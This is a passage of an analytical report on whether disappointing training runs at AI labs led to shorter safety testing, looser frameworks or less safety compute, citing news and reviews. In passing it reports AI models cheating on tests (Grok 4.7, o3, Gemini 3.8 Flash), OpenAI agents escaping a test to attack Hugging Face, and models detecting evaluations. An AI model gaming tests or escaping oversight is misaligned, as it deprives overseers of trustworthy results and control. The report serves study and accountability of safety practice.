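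Google's results probably did fall short of expectations, but the staff may have been comparing them with a forecast or only with what they had hoped for. Google still introduced Gemini 2.0 in December, as planned. It was also working on a reasoning model, but competition explains that at least as well as disappointment does, because OpenAI had just previewed o1. The reports don't compare safety testing before and after the disappointment, and Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro the next spring is a separate issue.

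The evidence for a shortfall in 2026 is better. In May, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June. On July 16 Bloomberg reported that it was months behind schedule, citing ten current and former employees. Google had changed the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, and the results had fallen short again, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026). (June had ended only about two weeks earlier, so "months" presumably refers to an internal schedule.)

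Google released smaller models instead of Gemini 3.5 Pro. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) describes three that came out on July 21, including one for finding software vulnerabilities that Google offered only to governments and selected partners. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September Google had released four Flash models in 106 days, while 3.5 Pro was still "coming soon". Fortune also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash.

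Google's decision to discard a weak flagship suggests that it kept its standard for capability. The smaller models it released in the meantime deserve as much attention. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came last in Gray Swan's tracker of cheating. Nothing connects that result to the delay, and 3.5 Pro might have done no better. But a study that looked only at how long Google tested its flagship would miss any safety problems in the smaller models.

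There are several rival explanations for the delay. Google told Reuters that it was "productively engaged with the U.S. government", whose security concerns had already held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so government review may have caused part of the delay. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees blamed low morale. A fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网科技's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026), adds that some were unhappy about an April agreement with the Pentagon and others were tired of always being behind. One employee who had worked on training said that Google had neglected coding agents while it hurried to defend its search business against ChatGPT.

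Google denied that morale was holding back its models and said that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If the employees are right, however, some departures helped cause the disappointing model. People who leave a lab around the time of a bad run may have other reasons for leaving.

### Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then its largest model, in March 2024 and promised a successor, Claude 3.5 Opus, "later this year". By October the company had removed that wording from some pages of its website. Two people told Bloomberg that Anthropic was having trouble developing the model. One said it beat the older Opus in tests, but by less than it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run.

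This is closer to a forecast shortfall than most of the complaints from 2024, because the comparison is with what a model of that size ought to achieve. But it comes from one person and combines two explanations, weak gains and high running costs. Suppose a large model costs five times as much to run as a small one and solves 60% of a customer's tasks instead of 55%. Each solved task then costs about 4.6 times as much, so hardly anyone would buy the large model even though it is better.

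A third explanation was a rumour that Anthropic had kept the model to help train smaller ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that no larger model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His statement leaves open whether Anthropic used 3.5 Opus for later models.

Anthropic said it changed its website because of a marketing decision to list only models that were available and had benchmark scores. Amodei said on a podcast in November 2024 that the company still planned to release 3.5 Opus, but repeatedly declined to give a date. He called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain. Around the same time, he said Anthropic saw no evidence of progress levelling off. Like Altman's "There is no wall", these two remarks are about scaling in general, not 3.5 Opus.

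The model was still unreleased in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025). Anthropic released its next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, later that month.

Anthropic's response was therefore to withhold the large model, keep improving the smaller ones and put more work into agents. Competition would have pushed it towards agents anyway. It released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model, which doesn't suggest that the setback had lowered its standards, although a more capable model also needed more protection. (Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 belongs with the models that labs held back for safety that year.)

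### DeepSeek

After the reasoning model R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, the Financial Times reported that August, citing three people. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems while training R1's successor, R2, on the Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Even with Huawei's engineers on site, DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on Ascend chips (The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*). One person called these problems the main reason that R2 missed its planned May launch and DeepSeek lost ground to rivals, according to an extract on OODA Loop.

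The Information had given a different explanation in June. As TechNode (2025) summarises it, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance, and American export restrictions had made Nvidia's H20 chips scarce. DeepSeek had trained R1 on 50,000 Nvidia chips, 30,000 of them H20s.

Both accounts could be true, since a company that can't train on Huawei's chips needs Nvidia's even more. But they describe different failures. A finished model that disappoints the chief executive has fallen short of at least his own standard, while a training run that breaks down on unfamiliar hardware is little evidence about the model's design. Both accounts also bear on the political argument over whether export controls work, so the people giving them may have had motives unrelated to R2.

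DeepSeek released V3.1, not R2, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had adapted the model's number format to Chinese chips that were about to come out. Later, when V4 was nearly finished, DeepSeek let Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, test its performance. Government pressure is a simpler explanation than escalation of commitment for why DeepSeek stuck with domestic chips after a failed run.

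We don't know how the failure affected DeepSeek's safety work. R1 and V3.1 are both open models, so outsiders could investigate part of this question without the company's help. Outsiders could run the same tests on both and check whether V3.1, the later model, refuses fewer dangerous requests.

### xAI

Musk expected to release Grok 5 by the end of 2025, but it was still unreleased in November 2026, when he predicted that it could overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within months. He also admitted, unusually for a chief executive before a launch, that Grok 4.8 would be "not as good" as Opus 5.5 in the meantime, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

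Grok 4.8 was late too. On September 14 Musk said it would finish training that week and start reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Eight weeks later, on November 10, he said it had entered reinforcement learning and blamed the slow progress partly on a rewrite of xAI's software (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026)). By December 6, the period Musk had given for the launch had passed and Grok 4.8 had still not come out (Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026)).

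Musk was unusually specific about an earlier delay. Grok 4.7 missed its date of September 12, probably because reinforcement learning had penalised long answers too heavily. The model gave up on hard tasks too early and did not check its work properly. The arithmetic behind such a fault is simple if each attempt earns

score = success − λ × length

where success is 1 or 0, length is in thousands of tokens and λ is the penalty. Suppose that a hard task takes 20,000 tokens and the model succeeds 40% of the time, while giving up takes 1,000 tokens. With λ = 0.01, trying earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 on average and giving up earns −0.01. With λ = 0.03, trying earns −0.2 and giving up earns −0.03, so training teaches the model to quit.

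The same penalty can encourage cheating, because printing the expected answer takes fewer tokens than working it out. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. xAI may have corrected the penalty before the release, so the penalty is only a possible cause.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and in March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" (Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026)). Six of its twelve co-founders had left since January. Musk admitted that Grok trailed its rivals at coding and hired two executives from Cursor, a coding start-up (The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*). It was at least the second time he had announced that he was rebuilding the company (The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up.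 Again*).

Some of the trouble was in the data centres. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had difficulty connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Researchers had also lost hours of work and some training progress to frequent power cuts in the early months. New managers, who took over in June, demanded more backup power and fuller testing before a data centre opens, even though this would probably slow construction (杨, *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*). So a company known for haste responded to failures by testing more, at least where the failures cost it money and paying customers noticed them.

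xAI treated safeguards for the public differently. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, drew on internal documents and more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X. From May 2025 Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular and promoted a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to it. xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer it had reversed that rule for some of them. Safety staff at X warned repeatedly that the tools could produce illegal images.

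In December 2025 xAI built its image editor into X. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. xAI later restricted some of the features and advertised new safety jobs.

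xAI was behind in users when it loosened its safeguards, and serious harm followed. The loosening came months before the rebuilding and before Grok 5 was late, so neither can have caused it. Competition and Musk's own taste are better explanations. He had wanted Grok to be edgy from the start. The investigation also reports that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, but without a figure for 2024, we can't tell whether the team had been cut.

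### What the press is likely to miss

News of troubled projects is more likely to leak than news of smooth ones. Suppose labs complete 100 large runs, and 20 disappoint. If reporters hear about ten of the disappointing runs and four of the other 80, then 71% of the runs in the news are disappointments, compared with 20% of all runs.

A failure is also easier to spot if the lab has promised the model in public. Observers noticed that Claude 3.5 Opus was missing because Anthropic had advertised it and then deleted the words "coming soon". xAI may look more chaotic than other labs partly because Musk posts its launch dates.

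The Financial Times story about DeepSeek appeared on several websites, which can make it look better supported than it is. All of these versions rely on the same three people.

Business reporters mostly ask about products, which is what investors want to know. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% after the July report on Gemini. Bloomberg's long article of November 2024 discusses data, costs and launch dates at three labs and doesn't mention safety testing. That is weak evidence that testing stayed the same. Suppose that labs shorten their tests after 40% of disappointing runs, and that reporters discover a quarter of those cuts. If no report of a cut appears after a particular run, the chance that the lab made one is still

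0.4 × 0.75 / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6) = 33%

The silence has lowered the estimate only from 40% to 33%. "Unknown" in the table below therefore doesn't mean "none".

| Company | Shortfall | Response | Reported effect on safety | Strength of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Orion below staff's hopes, 2024 | Released it as GPT-4.5 and built a smaller GPT-5 | Unknown | Moderate: anonymous staff, then public benchmarks |
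| Meta | Llama 4 and Behemoth, 2025 | New leaders and a new lab | Fuller safety reports, perhaps for other reasons | Strong: company documents and public rankings |
| Google | Gemini below expectations, 2024 | Launched Gemini 2.0 and worked on reasoning | Unknown | Weak: a few anonymous people |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Pro late and weak at coding, 2026 | Discarded candidates and released Flash models | Unknown | Fairly strong: a missed public date and ten employees |
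| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Opus, 2024 | Withheld it and improved smaller models | Unknown | Strong on the delay, weak on the cause |
| DeepSeek | R2, 2025 | Returned to Nvidia for training and released V3.1 | Unknown | Moderate: two reports that give different causes |
| xAI | Few users, 2025 | Loosened limits on sexual material | Millions of sexualised images | Strong: documents and former employees |
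| xAI | Late Grok models, 2026 | Rebuilt the company and its software | Unknown | Strong on the delays: Musk's own statements |

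## Did safety testing become shorter or looser?

The available evidence shows that OpenAI's safety testing became shorter, but it rarely links the change to a disappointing run. It comes from a few reporters who investigated the tests directly, and from which documents the labs published, published late or never published. Reporters who cover disappointing runs rarely ask what happened to the safety tests.

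### From months to days at OpenAI

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models for dangers, compared with months in the past. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week with newer models. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a summary on a personal website, also mentions a complaint that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released.

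OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. OpenAI did not dispute in either response that testers had less time.

Faster testing can make up for a shorter deadline, but only if it is much faster. The Financial Times also reported that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work. Suppose a danger takes two months to find on average, and testers have the same chance of finding it each day. Six months of testing would then find it about 95% of the time, and one week only about 11% of the time. Automation that made testers ten times faster would raise the one-week figure to 69%. To match six months of testing in one week, they would have to work about 26 times faster.

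City AM attributes the cuts to OpenAI's competition with Google, Meta and xAI. It doesn't mention a disappointing run, and o3, the model OpenAI was about to release, was one of the strongest of its time. Some of the cuts also came too early for Orion to have caused them. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week that spring, months before the first reports of Orion's problems. GPT-4 may also be a misleading baseline, since OpenAI had no close rival in 2022 and was testing a model of that ability for the first time.

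It is fairer to compare how much time one tester got with successive models. METR, the nonprofit that caught o3 cheating, got access to GPT-4.5 about a week before its release, to o3 about three weeks before and to GPT-5 about four weeks before. These periods lengthened, which suggests that OpenAI did not react to Orion by permanently cutting outside tests. GPT-4.5, the disappointing model, got the shortest test, but OpenAI may have thought that a weaker model needed less testing. We also can't infer much from METR's access about how long OpenAI's own testers had, and there are no equivalent figures for GPT-5.2, which came out ten days after the code red.

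### "Not a frontier model"

A line that OpenAI deleted from GPT-4.5's system card is the clearest sign that a disappointing run affected how a lab described its safety position. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The deleted line said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. The card explained that GPT-4.5 had no new frontier abilities compared with OpenAI's reasoning models and did worse than they did on most tests of dangerous capabilities.

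This was a fairly good inability argument because it relied on tests of dangerous abilities, not just commercial benchmarks. OpenAI still ran those tests, published the results and rated the model a medium risk overall. So the shortfall seems to have changed what OpenAI called the model more than how it tested it.

OpenAI used the same phrase less than seven weeks later, this time to explain why it had published no system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said the model, released on April 14, 2025, was not a frontier model. But GPT-4.1 was not a disappointment. OpenAI announced the same day that it would stop offering GPT-4.5, which did have a system card, to outside developers, because GPT-4.1 matched or beat it on many important abilities and cost much less.

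The lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped any tests. In May OpenAI added the model to a web page of safety scores, and its head of safety systems argued that the model was no more intelligent than o3. By then Owain Evans, an AI researcher at Oxford, had reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. OpenAI's argument was about the model's capabilities, but Evans had found a problem with how it tended to behave, which can occur even in a model that is no more intelligent than earlier ones.

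Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and the model went to the top of Chatbot Arena. Google didn't publish the model card, its shorter version of a system card, until April 16. It said that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety, but for three weeks people could use the model without seeing any test results. An earlier Gemini had disappointed Google's staff in late 2024, but a lab that has just taken the lead has its own reasons to release quickly, so the late card is weak evidence that the earlier setback mattered.

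### Staff warnings and a release date

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the report, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI did not add any security measures afterward.

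The reporters saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than most anonymous accounts. The employees objected to badly supervised tests, whereas the 2025 story was about short ones. Agents later escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, and better monitoring would probably have helped. But as with NASA's engineers, reporters are much more likely to dig up a warning that came true than one that didn't.

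A fuller summary, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), includes OpenAI's reply. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said OpenAI took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, but needed to improve faster. The summary also quotes Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, who thought OpenAI had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating its competitors than about strengthening its own systems.

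Growth and competition could explain this without a disappointing training run, and nobody has reported one in this case. The pressure came from a release date. A run that falls behind can make a release date harder to meet, but so can a schedule that was too ambitious from the start.

Good monitoring uses enough compute to make skipping it tempting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If that overhead applied to a whole training run on a fixed budget, it would raise the reducible loss in the earlier worked example by about 0.9%. A lab that had just missed its forecast by 1% would have to accept a further shortfall of nearly the same size to run the monitoring.

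### Weak results and later training

A model with weak results is less likely to be dangerous now, which can justify lighter tests. But weak results also give the lab a reason to keep training the model, which can add dangerous abilities after the tests are over.

Suppose a lab requires a month of expert testing for any model that can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. It expects its new model to complete 55%, but the model completes only 45%, so the lab skips the expert tests. The lab then spends two months on extra post-training to improve the model's programming. This also improves its hacking, and the released version completes 60% of the tasks. The disappointing run has led the lab to release a more dangerous model than it first expected, with less testing than if the run had gone to plan.

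The lab could avoid this by repeating the quick test at the end of post-training. The test takes little time, although a bad result would delay the launch by a month.

Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Bova and colleagues treat a test result as a lower bound, meaning that the model is at least as dangerous as what testers got it to do. To argue that a model can't do something dangerous, a lab needs an upper bound, so it has to show that its testers tried about as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as attackers will, or as its own post-training team will over the next few months. A tester who has three days with an early version of the model can provide little evidence of that.

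Even a sound inability argument can expire quickly, as Meta's argument about Muse Spark's weakness at hacking did within three months.

### How far a low-risk judgement can rest on weakness

Labs use inability arguments for strong models too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intended. The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the abilities needed to do serious harm unnoticed. The third is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout without Anthropic knowing. If one were, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

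In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

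Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A rough calculation shows why it matters which part of the argument carries the weight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 2% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50% chance that the safeguards then fail. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If the next model is much stronger and the middle figure rises to 40%, the risk becomes 2%, twenty times higher, although the safeguards and the alignment training are no worse than before. If the next run disappoints and the figure rises only to 10%, the risk is 0.5%. (These numbers are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR gives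 such figures.)

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had already agreed that the risk was low partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer example. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Part of it was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR thought too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable of it.

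That reason has weakened as the models have improved. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and its best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy to be informative, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

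The other parts of the argument cannot yet replace it. METR (2026) warned in March that alignment tests may be less informative when models detect that they are being tested. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that labs may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests.

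None of the Anthropic models in these reviews is known to have come from a disappointing run, so labs and reviewers would be using inability arguments even if every run met its forecast. A shortfall lets a lab use them for longer. This helps safety if the lab spends the extra time on better monitoring and alignment tests, but helps little if it spends all of it catching up.

### What triggers testing

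Whether a disappointing run reduces a lab's safety duties depends on what triggers them.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect of a disappointing run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A plausible chance that a release reaches a new level of danger | Can remove the trigger |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 version) | A large enough gain in ability, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements | Can delay the first trigger but not the second |
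| California's SB 53 | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | None |
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 operations | None at first, though the company can ask for an exemption |

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of danger. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Basing requirements on capability puts the most effort where the danger is greatest. But somebody at the lab has to decide whether a model could plausibly reach the next level, and an executive who wants to launch a disappointing model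 can readily argue that it couldn't.

Anthropic's 2024 policy was more exact. It required a full assessment if a new model's test results matched a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing. Suppose a lab plans a 4.5-fold increase and then misses its forecast by 1%. In the earlier example, that miss made a model perform as if trained with 18% less compute, so the increase is effectively 3.7-fold and the lab doesn't need to do the assessment. The six-month rule partly addressed this, because it could catch abilities that a lab added later while repairing the model.

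Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Nothing connects the change to a disappointing run. The policy became looser about stopping, but Anthropic now discloses more through regular risk reports that also discuss unreleased models.

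OpenAI loosened parts of its safety framework in April 2025, seven weeks after it released GPT-4.5. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version also allows OpenAI to lower its own required safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote.

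OpenAI can use this clause only after a rival has released such a system, so it is most likely to apply when OpenAI has fallen behind. There is a reasonable case for the clause, since strict safeguards on a dangerous model prevent less harm if a similar one is already available to everyone. But the lab that wants to launch also decides whether the extra risk is meaningful. Even if every lab followed the clause faithfully, each would be only a little more careful than the least careful lab, and all of them could still fall well below the original standard.

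The timing is not good evidence that GPT-4.5 prompted the clause. OpenAI also faced stronger competition from DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic that spring, which would have given it a reason to want the clause even if GPT-4.5 had succeeded. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again after the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause may not last.

### Legal duties that depend on compute

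California's SB 53 adds up the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. How good the model turns out to be makes no difference. GPT-4.5 is a useful example. If its chips ran as fast as Meta reported for Behemoth, even the low end of Epoch AI's estimates, 40,000 chips for 90 days, comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Had the law been in force in February 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to publish a report on GPT-4.5 whether or not it considered it a frontier model. (At half that speed, the low end would fall below the threshold.)

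Using more compute to repair a disappointing model can make the law apply to it. A run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations is just below the threshold of 10^26. If the run misses its forecast by 1% and the lab closes the gap with 22% more compute, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, which makes it harder to lower standards quietly after a bad run. But the law sets no minimum number of tests or days of testing. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the cost of a $500 million run.

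Making promises enforceable also gives labs a reason to promise less. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility.

The EU AI Act goes further, because it requires testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks it finds. By the earlier estimate of 5 × 10^25 operations, Behemoth was five times over the threshold. If Meta had planned to release Behemoth in Europe under these rules, it would have had to meet these requirements even though its engineers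 were struggling to improve the model.

When a company notifies the Commission of a model under the EU AI Act, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. A disappointing model is an obvious candidate, since the company can say it is too weak to be dangerous. The company has to persuade the regulator of this as well as its own executives.

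Compute thresholds can miss a smaller model that replaces a larger one, even if it is just as capable. Suppose a lab gives up on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and instead releases one trained with a tenth of the compute but better post-training. Based on Epoch AI's figures for reasoning models, the smaller model could be just as capable. At 0.2 × 10^26 operations, it would be well below California's threshold, so California would not require the lab to publish a risk assessment for it. It would still be at twice the European threshold, so the lab would have to test it before releasing it in the EU.

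## Did compute and staff move away from safety work?

Unlike pre-release testing, which lasts a few weeks or months, safety research goes on all year, and it needs chips and people that a lab could also use to repair a disappointing run. The best-documented dispute over those resources was at OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a safety team a large share of its compute and, by several accounts, never delivered it. That dispute began before anyone had reported problems with Orion.

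### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, six people familiar with the team said it had received far less, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

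OpenAI revised each team's compute budget every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team still published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

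The promise was so vague that a breach is hard to measure. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker article found that the team got around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That is a tenth or less of what the most generous reading required. It is consistent with the first three years of the last reading, but OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, before the larger share would have been due.

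The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If OpenAI had kept its pledge in full by setting aside a fifth of the compute it was using at the end of 2023, the equivalent of about 21,000 Nvidia H100 chips, that amount would have been 5% of its capacity a year later and only 1.2% by the end of 2025. These shares would be larger if the compute OpenAI had "secured" included chips on order.

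Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources supported his account and said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work. The sources said he had been the only member with enough influence to win compute for the team. A sixth source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

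This resembles Cyert and March's prediction that managers look for savings in the parts of a firm that can't easily defend themselves. But the team lost its defender in a fight over who ran the company, and Kahn's article doesn't mention a weak training run. Orion's disappointing results also came too late to be the cause. Epoch AI thinks the run behind GPT-4.5 probably began in May 2024, the month Leike resigned. Preparing for that run may have used chips his team wanted, but preparing for any large run would have done the same.

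OpenAI announced the 20% pledge at about the time it scrapped Arrakis, so the failure evidently didn't stop it from promising compute to safety research. The failure could have made the promise harder to keep, though there is no source for this.

### What labs have disclosed since

The most useful recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Anthropic published the estimate in September, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. The company argued that compute is among the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

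Anthropic's estimate covers only one week, so it can't show whether safety's 6% share of compute was rising or falling. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A second estimate, from after its training delay in November, would be the first direct evidence of how a lab's safety compute changes when a run goes off schedule.

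The 6% is a share of research and development compute, so it also excludes the chips that serve customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. If 60% of Anthropic's compute still goes to research and development, safety work gets about 3.6% of the total. At that share, safety work would have received roughly $350 million of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. All of Anthropic's computing in 2023 cost less than $500 million. A safety team at a growing lab can therefore have a small or shrinking share of compute and still get far more than it had before.

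The 20% overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is different from the old pledge. According to The Rundown AI, it is a share of the inference compute being monitored (the compute a model uses to produce its output), and it varies a lot between kinds of work. It would therefore apply to a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, but not to pretraining. Monitoring also isn't research, so if a lab counts it as safety work, safety's share of compute can rise without the researchers getting any more.

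Denain and Wu used the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai filed before going public to find what each company spent on research and development compute. They could separate spending on final training runs from the rest, but the rest combines experiments, synthetic data and basic research, with no separate figure for safety.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public mission and the interests of other people it affects. That duty doesn't set a minimum for safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is one commentator's reading of a document for investors, and Anthropic may spend more freely on safety than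 it wants to tell them.

A lab's published safety share also depends on what it counts as safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log and classify every job on their chips, and publish the totals about every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. They would count any project that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably does both, so a lab could report a much lower safety share under this rule than under its own.

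Dean and Larsen think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That may be good enough to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, which is their purpose. But if they mean 6% of all compute, a lab could cut its entire safety budget without exceeding the margin of error.

### Where the chips for a rerun could come from

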